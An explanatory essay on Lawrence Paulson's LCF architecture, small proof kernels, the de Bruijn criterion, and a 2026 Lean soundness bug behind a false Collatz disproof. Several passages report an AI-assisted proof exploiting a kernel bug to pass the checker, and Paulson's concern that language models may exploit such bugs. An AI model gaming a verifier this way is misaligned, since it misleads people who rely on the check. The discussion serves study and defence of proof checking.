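# Lawrence Paulson on the LCF architecture and small trusted proof kernels

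## Edinburgh LCF: how a small kernel protects theorems

Lawrence Paulson is emeritus professor of computational logic at the University of Cambridge and the creator of Isabelle, a proof assistant. A proof assistant is a program in which people or other programs build formal proofs that the computer checks step by step. In *Memories*, Paulson (2022) recounts coming to Cambridge in February 1982 to work on an earlier proof assistant, Edinburgh LCF, under two of its developers, Robin Milner and Mike Gordon. He rebuilt it as Cambridge LCF, and Gordon turned that code into HOL, a proof assistant originally meant for checking hardware designs. Paulson dates Isabelle to 1986. All four systems use the LCF architecture, in which any program may search for a proof but only the kernel, a small protected part of the proof assistant, can create a theorem.

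A formal proof starts from axioms in a precisely defined symbolic language and applies inference rules, which derive new theorems from old ones by their form alone. For instance, from the theorems φ and ψ, one may infer "φ and ψ". Each step is trivial, but a proof needs a great many of them. In *Computational Logic*, Paulson (2017) cites a calculation that the number 1, as the Bourbaki group of mathematicians defined it, expands to 4,523,659,424,929 symbols. Better definitions help, but formal proofs remain extremely long, so a usable proof assistant needs a lot of code to search for proofs, simplify formulas and fill in routine steps.

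Search code is long and intricate, and a mistake in it could let a false statement through. If the whole program has to be right, the user has to trust the whole program. *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof* (1997) records a remark by J Moore about the prover NQTHM: anyone who wanted to believe everything it had checked would do better to read the proofs than the code, because the code was longer than all the proofs. (That changed only when Shankar used NQTHM to prove Gödel's incompleteness theorem.)

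### From Stanford to Edinburgh

Milner's first system, Stanford LCF of 1972, checked proofs in a logic that Dana Scott had devised for reasoning about computable functions. The user stated a goal, split it into subgoals with a fixed set of commands, and proved the subgoals with a simplifier. As the commands ran, the program built data structures representing the formal proof, which could take up a lot of memory, as Gordon recounts in *From LCF to HOL*. The Stanford machine could address little more than 1 MB, which dozens of researchers shared, according to Paulson (2022) in *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture*. Available memory therefore limited the size of a proof. The same sequences of obvious steps also kept recurring, but users had no easy way to add their own commands.

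Around 1973 Milner moved to Edinburgh and began a successor. To save memory, he had the program carry out each step of a proof and then discard it, keeping only the theorem. Gordon compares this to a lecturer with a small blackboard who rubs out the earlier parts of a proof to make room for the later ones. Someone who walks in late cannot tell whether the lecturer derived a formula on the board or just wrote it down. Without the proofs, Milner needed another way to guarantee that every theorem in memory had come from the axioms by the rules.

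Milner found the guarantee in the programming language. With Lockwood Morris and Malcolm Newey, he designed a new one, ML (short for "metalanguage"), in which users could write their own proof procedures. ML has strict types, which mark each value as, say, a number, a piece of text or a formula. The type checker rejects any program that uses one kind of value where another belongs. ML also has abstract types, whose values the rest of a program can create only through a fixed list of operations. Paulson, Nipkow and Wenzel (2019), in *From LCF to Isabelle/HOL*, give the example of a dictionary. Other code may insert, update or delete entries, but it cannot access the tree that stores them.

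Milner made theorems an abstract type, thm, whose values could come only from the axioms and inference rules. Each rule became an ML function that takes theorems and returns a theorem. For example, CONJ, the function for "and", takes theorems φ and ψ and returns the theorem "φ and ψ". If a rule requires premises of a certain form, its function first checks the form and signals an error if it is wrong. A value of type thm holds a statement but no record of its proof. Its existence shows that the rules produced it because, as the preface to the Edinburgh LCF manual explains, "only inferences can compute such values". Paulson (2012) quotes this preface at the start of his talk, *LCF + Logical Frameworks = Isabelle (25 Years Later)*.

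### A kernel with three rules

A toy logic with a single connective, implication (→), is enough to show the mechanism. Mathematicians often reason under temporary assumptions, so a theorem here has two parts, a set of assumptions and a conclusion, with the sign ⊢ between them. {A} ⊢ B means that B follows from A. ⊢ B, with nothing on the left, means that B holds outright. The letters Γ and Δ stand for any sets of assumptions. The kernel offers three operations:

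- *assume* takes a formula A and returns {A} ⊢ A.
- *introduce* takes a formula A and a theorem Γ ⊢ B. It returns Γ − {A} ⊢ A → B, so that A leaves the assumptions and becomes the premise of an implication.
- *apply* takes two theorems, Γ ⊢ A → B and Δ ⊢ A, and returns Γ ∪ Δ ⊢ B. If the first is not an implication, or the second does not match its premise, it signals an error.

Other code may read the two parts of a theorem and pass theorems around, but it has no fourth way of making one. Three calls prove that A implies (B implies A):

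1. *assume* A gives {A} ⊢ A.
2. *introduce* B gives {A} ⊢ B → A. (B was not among the assumptions, so taking it out changes nothing. The step is still legitimate: if A holds, it holds whether or not B does.)
3. *introduce* A gives ⊢ A → (B → A).

The program can now throw away the first two theorems.

Suppose next that someone runs a proof procedure to get ⊢ A, where A is a bare letter about which the logic has no axioms. The procedure may be buggy, or its author may want to cheat. It can stop with an error or run forever. It can call *assume* and return {A} ⊢ A, which is a theorem, but one that lists A as an assumption on the left. The only operation that removes an assumption is *introduce*, and that would turn the conclusion into A → A. The procedure can't build the theorem directly either. It can pair an empty set with the formula A, but the result has the type of a pair, not the type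 thm, and the type checker rejects any program that uses it as a theorem.

No longer sequence of calls can produce ⊢ A either. We can call a theorem good if its conclusion is true whenever all its assumptions are true. Everything that *assume* returns is good. If Γ ⊢ B is good, so is the result of *introduce*. To see why, suppose the remaining assumptions hold. If A is false, A → B is true. If A is true, then all of Γ is true, so B is true and so is A → B. The result of *apply* is also good if both its inputs are, because whenever all their assumptions hold, A → B and A are true, and therefore B is true. Every value of type thm is therefore good, however many calls produced it. But ⊢ A has no assumptions, so it would be good only if A were always true, and a bare letter can be false. This argument depends only on three short functions, so a million lines of search code elsewhere in the program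 would not change it.

### Working backwards

Forward proof is awkward for people because they have to know where to begin. Step 1 above looks arbitrary until the reader has seen step 3. It is easier to work backward from the desired statement, and Edinburgh LCF introduced tactics for this purpose. A tactic is a program that takes a goal and returns a list of simpler subgoals, along with a function called the validation. Once the user has proved the subgoals, the validation takes the resulting theorems and is supposed to build the theorem for the original goal through the kernel. Goals are ordinary data, not values of type thm, so any code can create any goal.

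Given the goal A → (B → A), a tactic for implication returns one subgoal, "prove B → A, assuming A", and a validation that will call *introduce* with A. Applied to that subgoal, it returns "prove A, assuming A and B" and a validation that will call *introduce* with B. A second tactic finds the goal among its assumptions and returns an empty list of subgoals and a validation that calls *assume*. Running the validations from last to first makes the same three kernel calls as before. Users of Edinburgh LCF had to name every list of subgoals and every validation by hand. One of the first things Paulson did at Cambridge was to write a package that kept track of these for them. Users could also combine tactics with operators such as THEN, ORELSE and REPEAT to write their own search strategies.

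A faulty tactic might reduce the goal A to the subgoal A → A. The user easily proves the subgoal, the list of goals is empty, and the proof looks finished. But the validation has to derive ⊢ A from ⊢ A → A, and the kernel has no operation for that, so the validation fails or returns some other theorem. An invalid tactic "doesn't violate soundness, but it wastes your time", as Paulson told his audience in 2012. An error in the code of an inference rule is far worse, since it could allow the system to assert false statements.

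Gordon describes how HOL users could also call outside software, such as a tautology checker written in C or a computer algebra system, to find an answer that HOL then validated by formal inference. The drawback is that every proof, however it was found, has to expand into primitive steps. Some people argued that this was incompatible with acceptable performance. Gordon replied that programmers had learned to write procedures that expanded fully and still ran fast enough for many applications.

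Isabelle keeps the protected type but changes what is in it. In the older systems, a programmer had to code every inference rule twice, once in the kernel and once as a tactic, and a logic could have dozens of rules. Paulson instead put a general-purpose logic into the kernel, in which people can write the rules of other logics as formulas, much as a textbook would print them. A single mechanism then combines these rules in either direction. This made the kernel bigger, and Gordon observes that it is considerably more complex than HOL's because it includes higher-order unification, an elaborate procedure for matching formulas that contain unknown functions.

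### What remains trusted

When Matthias Schmalz asked on the Isabelle mailing list in 2012 how far one could rely on the system, he and those who replied named most of what the architecture leaves to trust:

- The logic, including any axioms that users add. In Edinburgh and Cambridge LCF people introduced new constants and types by asserting axioms, and a false axiom yields false theorems by impeccable steps.
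- The code of the kernel. Mark Adams, who wrote a prover called HOL Zero, counted about 500 lines for HOL Light, a compact version of HOL, and a few thousand for most others. Early LCF users found a serious bug every year or so, mostly from clashes between variable names, as Paulson, in *Isabelle*, admits.
- The programming language, its libraries and its compiler.
- The operating system and the hardware.

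The survey *QED at Large* (2020) observes that the LCF approach in effect reduces the soundness of the logic to the soundness of the host language's type system. Paulson (2026), in *Why not just use Lean?*, writes that ML's abstraction barriers make it "impossible to cheat". This is true if the type system has no loopholes, but not every dialect of ML meets that condition. Adams listed two dangerous features of OCaml, the dialect in which HOL Light runs: strings that a program can alter after creating them, and Obj.magic, a function that overrides the type checker. He also said that he could prove a falsehood in HOL Light in about five lines of ML without leaving a trace. Isabelle deliberately lets trusted external components create theorems, but Paulson says that normal proofs never use this feature and that the system tracks every theorem that depends on it.

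A person reading the result also relies on the code that turns typed input into formulas and formulas back into text. Gordon imagines an interface that translates "true" into "false" on the way in and reverses the translation on the way out. The kernel would be working correctly, but the user would be badly misled. Paulson, who also took part in the 2012 exchange, thought the worry rather out of proportion. He had seen many pieces of work spoilt by unrealistic models and incorrect axioms, but none by a soundness bug (an error that lets a proof assistant accept a false statement as a theorem). In 2022 he compared the LCF approach with the de Bruijn criterion, the rival requirement that a proof assistant produce full proofs for an independent program to check. He conceded in that comparison that a sceptic must trust the LCF kernel, because the system supplies no such proof.

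### What "LCF" means

LCF first stood for "Logic for Computable Functions", Milner's name for a logic that Scott devised in 1969 but did not publish until 1993. Hardly anyone uses that logic now. Stanford LCF, the first LCF system, implemented it but stored its proofs and had no protected type of theorems, so it was not an LCF-style proof assistant, as Paulson remarks in *50 years of proof assistants*. HOL is one, although it uses higher-order logic, a comparatively simple typed logic, instead.

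Edinburgh LCF also popularized tactics and backward proof, and people sometimes call a system "LCF" because it has them. Paulson wants to reserve "LCF architecture" for the abstract type alone, but usage, including his own, is less consistent. *QED at Large* counts Coq (now Rocq) and Lean in the LCF family, and Paulson wrote in his 2017 survey that Coq adopted the LCF architecture, though both systems also build and keep proof objects, the complete low-level records of proofs that Milner had set out to eliminate.

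Paulson is most annoyed when people confuse the LCF architecture with propositions as types, the principle that each statement is a type and a proof of it is a value of that type. Under that principle, A → (B → A) is a type of functions, and to prove it one writes a function that takes a proof of A, then a proof of B, and returns the proof of A. Checking the proof means checking the function's type. In Edinburgh LCF, by contrast, {A} ⊢ A and ⊢ A → (B → A) both have type thm, and ML's type checker has no information about which proposition each theorem proves. It only stops code outside the kernel from making values of that type. As Paulson (2025) puts it in *Why don't you use dependent types?*, type checking happens in the implementation language rather than in the logic. Talia Ringer, a researcher with a background in type theory, wrote on the Isabelle mailing list that this separation makes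 the design so counterintuitive to people like her. Paulson recalls explaining it at length to one of the world's leading experts on functional programming, who he thinks left unconvinced. Isabelle's history is good evidence that the two ideas are independent, because the first logic Paulson built on its LCF-style kernel was Martin-Löf's type theory, which does treat propositions as types.

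## Systems that store proofs: Paulson's case against the de Bruijn criterion

When Milner decided to discard proofs, a system that kept them already existed. The Dutch mathematician N. G. de Bruijn had started AUTOMATH, a formal language for mathematics with a program to check texts written in it, in the late 1960s. De Bruijn points out in *Checking Mathematics with Computer Assistance* that Leibniz and Boole had played with the idea, but they had no machines to carry it out. AUTOMATH had no automation, so its users had to supply every detail of a proof. Even so, by 1977 Jutting had used it to formalise Landau's *Foundations of Analysis*, which constructs the complex numbers from pure logic. Paulson says nobody matched this for 20 years.

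A program that checks complete proofs can be short, because it only has to confirm that each step follows one of a few rules. In *The Challenge of Computer Mathematics*, Barendregt and Wiedijk say that a proof assistant meets the de Bruijn criterion if it allows "independent checking by a small program". The proof may be several megabytes long, but a mathematician or logician can inspect the checker, and anyone who doubts the result can use a different one. Barendregt (2007), in *Proofs of Correctness in Mathematics and Industry*, explains that the checker should be simple because, if one tool verifies a product and another verifies that tool, the chain of verification has to stop somewhere.

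The best-known systems of this kind today are Rocq and Lean. Mario Carneiro writes in *Lean4Lean* (2024) that Lean's developers promoted its multiple external checkers from the beginning. A slide deck from Lean (2026) lists a reference kernel in C++, two more in Rust and one in Lean, and adds that anyone can build another.

### What the checker reads

Rocq and Lean follow propositions as types, so their proof of A → (B → A) is the function from the previous section, which returns the first of its two inputs. In the usual notation it is

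λa:A. λb:B. a

where "λa:A." begins a function whose input, a, is a proof of A. This expression is the proof object. To check it, a program reads from left to right:

1. It notes that a has type A.
2. It notes that b has type B.
3. It reaches the result, a, and looks up its type, A. The inner function therefore has type B → A, and the whole expression has type A → (B → A).
4. It compares this type with the statement that the object is supposed to prove.

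If the last letter were b, the type would be A → (B → B), and the checker would reject the object as a proof of A → (B → A).

The object contains the same steps as the three calls to the toy kernel in the previous section. The final a corresponds to *assume*, and the two λs to the two uses of *introduce*. An LCF system performs these steps and keeps only the theorem, while Rocq or Lean stores them. Neither design relies on the proof script, the higher-level text that guided the proof assistant.

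| | LCF architecture | De Bruijn criterion |
|---|---|---|
| What the system stores | The statement of the theorem | The statement and the proof object |
| Who can recheck it | Anyone who reruns the script in the same proof assistant | Anyone with a checker for the logic, including one they wrote themselves |
| What a sceptic must trust | The logic, the kernel, and the type system and compiler of its language | The logic, the sceptic's own checker and whatever runs it |
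| Cost in memory | Small, since the program can discard each step | Grows with the proof; Paulson mentions figures from tens of megabytes to 4 GB |

### How much memory?

Paulson's first objection, which Milner had raised before him, was that proof objects fill up memory. In January 2022 Paulson was writing on a machine with 32 GB, roughly 30,000 times what the Stanford computer could address. He argued that proofs had grown as fast as computers and that it was still not hard to run out of memory. He used his 32 GB to run six outside proof engines alongside Isabelle and to work with large libraries. He also noted, with some irritation, that people who look down on systems without proof objects seem happy to accept the many tricks Coq users have for keeping those objects small.

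His later figures differ by a factor of about a hundred. In April 2026 Paulson called it "nuts" to "waste tens of megabytes on giant terms that denote nothing". In *AI and Isabelle*, a workshop talk from the same year, he asked on a slide, "Who needs 4GB proof objects?" He doesn't name the proofs he has in mind or give measurements. Both figures could be right, since the size depends on the proof. Tens of megabytes is about a thousandth of the memory of his 2022 machine, and 4 GB is an eighth. The objection is therefore serious for very large proofs but weak for ordinary ones, especially as a system can move a finished proof object to disk.

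### Proof irrelevance

Paulson's second objection is that the contents of a proof object make no difference. In dependent type theory, a function can take a proof as one of its inputs. The standard example is division, where x/y would need a third input, a proof that y ≠ 0, to rule out division by zero. The value of x/y would then depend on that proof, so two people who had proved y ≠ 0 in different ways would have different versions of x/y. Paulson recounts that de Bruijn recognized this problem 50 years ago and wanted proof irrelevance, which means that any two proofs of the same statement count as equal.

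Rocq and Lean both have a special category for statements, Prop. According to Paulson, all proof objects for a statement in Prop evaluate to the same value, so the systems have no reason to keep them. (This is true of Lean. In Rocq two proofs in Prop are not automatically equal, although users can add an axiom that makes them so.)

The argument shows that later work cannot depend on which proof someone found, but not that an outsider can do without the proof. Even if all proofs of a statement are equal, a checker still reads the proof object to determine whether the statement has one. Proof irrelevance lets a system discard the object once everyone who wants to check it has done so. Barendregt and Wiedijk also mention extracting programs from stored proofs, a use unrelated to distrust. Paulson's point about Prop does not cover proofs kept for that purpose.

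### Checking a stranger's proof

The third objection is that a second check is redundant because the abstract type of theorems already makes cheating impossible. The loopholes in OCaml described in the previous section weaken this claim.

A stored proof helps most when the person checking it distrusts the person who wrote it. A HOL Light proof script is an ML program, so rerunning a stranger's script means running their code in the same process as the kernel. A proof object is only data, so the person checking it can copy it to another machine and read it with their own checker, without running any of the stranger's code.

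Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, made a similar argument after a bug in Lean's kernel let through a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture (see the next section). The bug was reachable only through metaprogramming, which lets users write programs that build proofs inside Lean, and some people proposed restricting it. In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, de Moura (2026) called this misguided because an attacker could instead write Lean's compiled files directly or modify memory. He argued that the kernel has to reject bad terms by itself, in its own process, and described this separation as "one of the main advantages of proof terms".

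Lean users get that advantage only if they do the separate check. In July 2026 Patrick Hulin, with help from GPT-5.6 Sol, found another bug, which a malicious program could exploit only from inside the kernel's process. According to the release note (Lean 2026), a program in that position already has more direct ways to get a bad proof accepted. The bug did not affect the recommended procedure for checking proofs that might be fraudulent, which uses a tool called comparator. A Lean user who skips that procedure is in much the same position as someone running a stranger's script in HOL Light.

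Paulson had conceded in 2022 that an LCF system gives a sceptic no certificate to check independently, but he didn't think this mattered much. He imagined a contractor who is paid to verify an operating system, cuts corners and hides it, perhaps by tampering with how the proof assistant displays formulas. He thought that designing proof assistants to guard against such a threat "smacks of paranoia". He also thought a certificate wouldn't persuade a sceptical mathematician, who would see an independent checker as just more code.

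By 2026 Paulson was asking his workshop audience what would happen if a language model exploited a soundness bug. His remedy, discussed in a later section, is for people to read the proofs. But this risk also makes the case for certificates stronger than it was in 2022. A program that tries whatever the kernel might accept could exploit a soundness bug by accident, and a second checker with different code might catch the invalid proof.

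### Protecting the kernel without a type system

Dominic Mulligan's Supervisionary, a kernel for the logic of the HOL system, keeps Milner's design but replaces the part that depends on the programming language. Mulligan observes in *All watched over by machines of loving grace* that in an ordinary LCF system, the kernel and the untrusted search code run in one process, and only the type system keeps them apart. Operating systems must also protect their kernel from untrusted applications, but they do so by running it with higher privileges and giving it memory that applications cannot access. Applications use its services through a fixed list of system calls.

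Supervisionary keeps formulas and theorems in private memory of this kind. A program outside the kernel has only handles, which are numbers that identify them. For an *introduce* step, for instance, it would pass the handles of a formula and a theorem. The kernel looks both up, applies the rule, stores the new theorem and returns its handle. A program cannot obtain an unproved theorem by inventing a number, because either the number identifies nothing suitable and the call fails, or it identifies a theorem that the kernel has already derived.

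Search code can therefore be written in any language that can make the calls. Mulligan wrote the kernel in Rust and runs it as an extension of a virtual machine for WebAssembly, a portable format for compiled programs. The user no longer has to trust ML's type system but must trust the virtual machine to keep the two memories apart. Supervisionary also loses some of Milner's memory saving because it never deletes an entry. It keeps every intermediate theorem, though it stores identical ones only once. It doesn't record how it derived them, so a sceptic still gets no certificate.

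### Speed and reflection

Critics of LCF have complained more about the time it takes to expand every proof into primitive steps than about certificates. The main alternative is reflection, in which the user proves once, inside the system, that a procedure gives correct answers, and the system then accepts those answers without replaying the inferences.

John Harrison, who wrote HOL Light, surveyed this approach in *Metatheory and Reflection in Theorem Proving* (1995). One of his examples, which goes back to the logician Leśniewski, concerns formulas built only from letters and ≡ ("if and only if"). Such a formula is provable exactly when every letter occurs an even number of times. In (p ≡ q) ≡ (q ≡ p), p and q each occur twice, so the formula is a theorem. With reflection, a program could establish this by counting letters, whereas an LCF procedure has to derive the formula by rearranging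 it step by step.

Harrison quoted four papers that dismissed LCF as too slow or too limited in such cases, and found no theory or case study to support any of them. He thought the slowdown had been exaggerated. Much of the work in a hard proof is search, which needs no kernel calls. A program may go through millions of formulas to find a short proof, and only that proof has to pass through the kernel. Even where inference dominates, he thought, the LCF version would usually be slower by a constant factor rather than hopelessly slower on large problems. He tested this on binary decision diagrams, a data structure that hardware designers use to check large logical formulas, because he expected them to be a bad case. His LCF version was about 40 times slower than a direct one in ML. Arithmetic worried him more, because a processor adds two numbers directly while the kernel has to derive the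 sum by inference.

He also saw a gap in reflection between the function proved correct in the logic and the fast code, which is written in a real programming language. No system he surveyed had a full formal justification for moving from one to the other. In an LCF system, the user would also have to bypass the abstract type's protection to add the new rule.

Systems based on type theory partly avoid this because their logic already contains a programming language, and the checker can run functions written in it. For example, the proof of the four colour theorem requires checking 633 configurations, which involves millions of cases. Barendregt and Wiedijk explain that if the system recorded every step of that computation, the proof would be about as long as the computation. Systems that store proofs often let the checker redo the computation instead. This makes the proof object much smaller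 and weakens Paulson's complaint about memory, but the checker is no longer quite so simple. Barendregt and Wiedijk admit that this puts "somewhat of a strain" on the de Bruijn criterion, but they defend the approach because the basic steps of computation are simple. An independent checker must still be fast enough to repeat the computation.

Harrison doubted the practical value of reflection in 1995, but it is no longer in doubt now that Georges Gonthier has used reflection to prove the four colour theorem in Coq. But LCF kernels have also managed very large computations. A commenter who had worked on Flyspeck, the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture about packing spheres, told zozbot234 in a 2025 forum exchange that he had handled its linear inequalities with a fast engine outside the kernel. Alexey Solovyev later redid that part in HOL Light using the kernel alone. The commenter took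 this as proof that a simple LCF kernel can be fast enough even at that scale.

### Certificates from an LCF system

An LCF-style prover can also store proofs fairly easily, because every theorem passes through a few functions and each one only has to record what it did. Harrison reports that Wong had already done this for HOL in 1993. A prover without such a kernel would first have to be modified to produce primitive inferences, which Harrison compares to writing a second, LCF-style mode for it. A 1991 British Ministry of Defence standard recommended passing the final proof to a separate checker of perhaps ten pages.

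Isabelle has had optional proof terms, its version of proof objects, since Stefan Berghofer and Tobias Nipkow added them around 2000. For A → (B → A), the term is the λ-expression above in another notation. It records the two assumptions and a number that points to the outer one. Berghofer and Nipkow also wrote a checker, but it fed the terms back through Isabelle's own kernel, so a kernel error could have affected both the original proof and the check.

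Roßkopf and Nipkow (2022), in *A Formalization and Proof Checker for Isabelle's Metalogic*, built a proof checker separate from Isabelle's kernel. They defined Isabelle's underlying logic in about 300 lines and proved that whatever their checker accepts is provable in that logic. They preferred this to verifying the kernel itself, whose code is optimised for speed and uses multithreading, which had once led to a soundness problem.

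They ran the checker on parts of Isabelle's standard distribution, on a computer with 32 GB of memory:

| Material | Lines | Total running time |
|---|---|---|
| First-order logic | 4,500 | 40 seconds |
| Set theory | 55,000 | 12 minutes |
| Early theories of higher-order logic | 29,000 | 110 minutes |

Checking took over 90% of that time. Higher-order logic was slow partly because of type classes, Isabelle's way of stating a result once for every structure of a given kind, such as all rings. Roßkopf and Nipkow call the checker inefficient and suggest several ways to speed it up. A sceptic would also have to trust the front end that reads the user's text, 150 lines of unverified code connecting the checker to Isabelle, and Isabelle/HOL itself, because they proved the checker correct in it. They regard trusting Isabelle/HOL as inevitable, because one has to trust some prover to start with.

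Paulson's concession therefore describes how people normally use an LCF system, not a limit of the architecture. Isabelle users who have no sceptic to convince can leave proof terms off and avoid the overhead. But checking proof terms was far from routine when Roßkopf and Nipkow published. They had checked only the first part of the main library, and they next aimed to check the rest and then real applications, including the checker's own correctness proof.

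## The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture: does a smaller kernel fail less often?

The complaints about memory use and redundancy concern efficiency. In July 2026, a false proof in Lean gave Paulson grounds for a more serious complaint, that systems which store proofs also let errors in by putting too much into their kernels.

The Collatz conjecture concerns a procedure that can start from any positive whole number. Each step halves the number if it is even, or multiplies it by three and adds one if it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The conjecture is that every starting number eventually reaches 1, and extensive testing has found no exception.

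On 25 July Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean proof that the Collatz conjecture is false. The proof had no gaps, and both Lean and a week-old version of nanoda accepted it. Nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in Rust, is the main external checker for Lean. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced Kumar's proof to a short proof of False, a statement that can never hold. Every statement follows from False, so the same method could also have proved the conjecture. Lean's developers had a fix ready one hour after Gopinathan's report, according to de Moura.

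The fault was in the kernel's treatment of nested inductive types. An inductive type has values built only from a fixed list of constructors. For example, a natural number is either zero or the successor of a natural number. The type is nested if it occurs inside another type, as when each node of a tree carries a list of smaller trees. Lean's kernel rewrites such a declaration into a simpler form, and it dropped one part without checking it. Ordinary Lean source could not trigger the fault because the front end, which translates the source for the kernel, checks that part. Kumar's proof used metaprogramming to send the declaration straight to the kernel.

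Nanoda did not have this bug, as the Lean Language Reference's release note *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) points out. It checked the part that the kernel skipped. But the old version had an unrelated bug, which Jeremy Chen had reported and its maintainers had fixed a week before Gopinathan's report. Kumar's proof put an expression that the old nanoda wrongly accepted in the one place the kernel didn't check, so the false proof needed a different bug in each program. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence, but he can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda.

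Kumar also used the disproof "cheekily" to launch a company that relies on Candle, according to *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, a wager between two people who work on formal methods. He is a co-author of Candle, a proof assistant whose developers have proved it correct. One of the two bettors adds that anyone who reviewed the proof, including Anthropic's Claude, could tell it was cheating.

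### Theft and honest toil

On 30 July, Paulson (2026) replied in *Why is it all in the kernel?* that he was not gloating, since Isabelle had also had soundness bugs and someone might find a monstrous new one the next day. He objected to how much Lean's kernel has to do. He quoted Bertrand Russell's 1919 remark that postulating what we want has the advantages of theft over honest toil. In Paulson's view, a proof assistant that builds inductive types into its kernel is postulating them, and the honest alternative is to construct them from a few axioms.

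The natural numbers show what the toil involves. Higher-order logic doesn't start with them. It has an axiom of infinity, which provides a type containing an element z and a function s. The function never returns z, and it never returns the same result for two different inputs. So z can serve as zero and s as "add one". But the type may also contain junk, elements that one never reaches by starting at z and applying s again and again. To get rid of the junk, define an operation F on sets of elements:

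F(X) = {z} ∪ {s(x) : x ∈ X}

F is monotone, which means that enlarging X never removes anything from F(X). Call a set X closed if F(X) ⊆ X, so that it contains z and also contains s(x) whenever it contains x. Let N be the set of elements that belong to every closed set. Then:

1. N is closed. If X is any closed set, then N ⊆ X, so F(N) ⊆ F(X) ⊆ X. Since F(N) lies inside every closed set, it lies inside N.
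2. N = F(N). Step 1 gives F(N) ⊆ N, and applying F to both sides gives F(F(N)) ⊆ F(N). So F(N) is itself closed, and N, which lies inside every closed set, lies inside F(N). This makes N a fixed point of F. It is the least one, because every fixed point is a closed set.
3. Induction works on N. Suppose that z has some property, and that s(x) has it whenever x does. Then the set of elements with the property is closed, so it contains all of N.

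The kernel then needs only a general rule that turns a non-empty set into a new type, and everything else is ordinary proof. Lists and trees need different operations in place of F, and Isabelle code outside the kernel carries out the whole construction from the user's declaration. Recursive functions take more work, because one has to find a relation under which each recursive call gets a smaller input and inputs can't keep shrinking forever, then prove by induction that a function satisfying the equations exists. Paulson compares the job to breaking rocks and says he can see why implementers choose theft.

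A Lean user declares a type with two constructors, zero and successor. The kernel checks that the declaration has a permitted form, then supplies the induction principle and the rules for computing with the type. It doesn't prove any of this from simpler principles, so it has to reject every bad declaration. Suppose someone declares a type D with a constructor that makes a different element of D out of each set of elements of D. By Cantor's theorem, a collection always has more subsets than elements, so D can't exist. In Isabelle, the construction would fail even if the code attempting it had a bug, because nobody can prove that D has enough elements. Lean's kernel needs a check that rejects D, and without it users could prove False. The Collatz bug was also a missing check, though a less obvious one.

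Paulson writes that notions derived in this way "cannot lead to contradictions". That is right as long as the kernel handles definitions correctly, for example by rejecting circular definitions and types made from empty sets.

### Do inductive types have to be in the kernel?

Paulson admitted that he wasn't sure why dependent type theories don't derive recursion from something more basic. In the 1980s he had constructed a large class of recursive functions inside Martin-Löf's type theory, using only what the theory already provided. The accepted solution was instead to add a general form of recursion to the theory, and years later he found a citation of his paper that wrongly said he had done this.

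One reason to build inductive types into the kernel is computation. Lean's kernel often has to decide whether two expressions are equal, and it does so partly by evaluating them. When a function on the natural numbers is defined by recursion, the kernel can automatically replace its value at n + 1 with an expression involving its value at n, because the type is built in. If the type were derived instead, this equation would be a theorem that proofs had to invoke explicitly.

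Lean's kernel also contains less than Paulson's title suggests. He mentions soundness bugs in Rocq caused by pattern matching in recursive functions. The Lean Language Reference's *Inductive Types* explains that Lean translates recursive functions into recursors, the basic form of recursion that comes with each inductive type. The kernel only has to type-check the result, with no separate check that the function terminates.

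Lean's own history is better evidence for Paulson's view. According to Carneiro's *Lean4Lean*, nobody reported a soundness bug in the Lean 3 kernel throughout its release history. Lean 4's developers extended that kernel for speed, adding arithmetic on large numbers, nested inductive types and a built-in way to extract the components of a structure. Soundness bugs followed, and Carneiro calls this a cautionary tale.

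The false disproof doesn't support everything Paulson says. He compares keeping proof objects to towing a spare car everywhere on a trailer. The trailer's weight makes the first car break down, and then the spare doesn't work either. But Lean 3 also stored proofs, so proof objects can't account for the difference between the two versions. Isabelle can record proof terms without building data types into its kernel. The extra kernel features are a more likely cause than the proof objects.

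Some Lean users had already asked Paulson's question. In *Inductive constructions*, a thread in the Lean community's chat archive, Johnson (2022) reported that he had rebuilt all the inductive types in one of Lean's core files from three of them. He asked whether three were always enough and, if so, why the kernel handled inductive types at all.

Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, came close to an answer while trying to do something else. In *Riemann con leche* (2026), he says that on 30 July, the day of Paulson's post, he asked Claude to modify nanoda so that it would justify each of its steps in a small LCF-style proof system for set theory. Every Lean expression e would stand for a set, written [e]. The checker would have to prove [e] = [e′] whenever it simplified e to e′, and [e] ∈ [t] whenever it found that e had type t. Each proof it accepted would then also have a justification in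 a simpler logic, though this would not show that the checker was correct in general.

After a few weeks the program could handle a sizeable part of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, but it was too slow for practical use. Translating everything into set theory took a lot of bookkeeping, and the set-theoretic facts contained too little information. In type theory, if a function applied to an argument has a type, the checker can conclude that the argument was of the right kind for the function. The corresponding fact about sets is only that the result belongs to some set, which doesn't establish that the argument was in the function's domain. The program had to work that out again before each such step, just to build the justification. Breitner called this extra work the "certification tax", and he abandoned the project.

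He kept one piece of it. To justify nested inductive types, he had written code that constructs them from simpler ones and proves, as ordinary Lean theorems, that the results obey the expected equations. He extended it into a separate tool, *lean-inductive-models*, which he announced on 17 August. It can construct any inductive type that Lean allows from five basic ones: equality, quotients, a type with a single element, dependent pairs and the natural numbers. So Lean's type theory is expressive enough for honest toil. The price is that the equations of a constructed type may be theorems where the kernel would otherwise just compute, and Breitner's abandoned checker shows how expensive explicit justification can become. (His checker justified far more than inductive types, so it doesn't measure the cost of moving only those out of the kernel.)

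### Can a second checker catch what the kernel misses?

Paulson also wrote that he knew of no case of an independent checker catching a soundness error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. In the Collatz case, he noted, the checker nanoda "was also fooled". If a second check never catches anything, storing proofs to allow one is a waste.

Paulson wrote this two days before de Moura explained what had happened to nanoda. The version that accepted the proof was out of date, and the current one already had a fix for the bug that Kumar's proof relied on. De Moura concluded that people who rely on an independent checker need current versions of both the checker and Lean. Lean's developers run an online service that compares proofs with the statements they are meant to prove. It now uses nanoda by default, and the developers track new versions of nanoda daily.

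De Moura also reported more direct evidence against Paulson's claim. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had used an AI system specialised in cybersecurity to look for further mistakes in Lean's kernel. It found several, and nanoda caught them all. De Moura lists six patches for these mistakes but doesn't describe the tests. Presumably nanoda rejected declarations that the kernel had accepted. This shows that a second checker can stop a proof that exploits a kernel bug. It is weaker evidence about how often that happens in practice, because the bugs were found by a deliberate search, not by someone submitting a false theorem in good faith.

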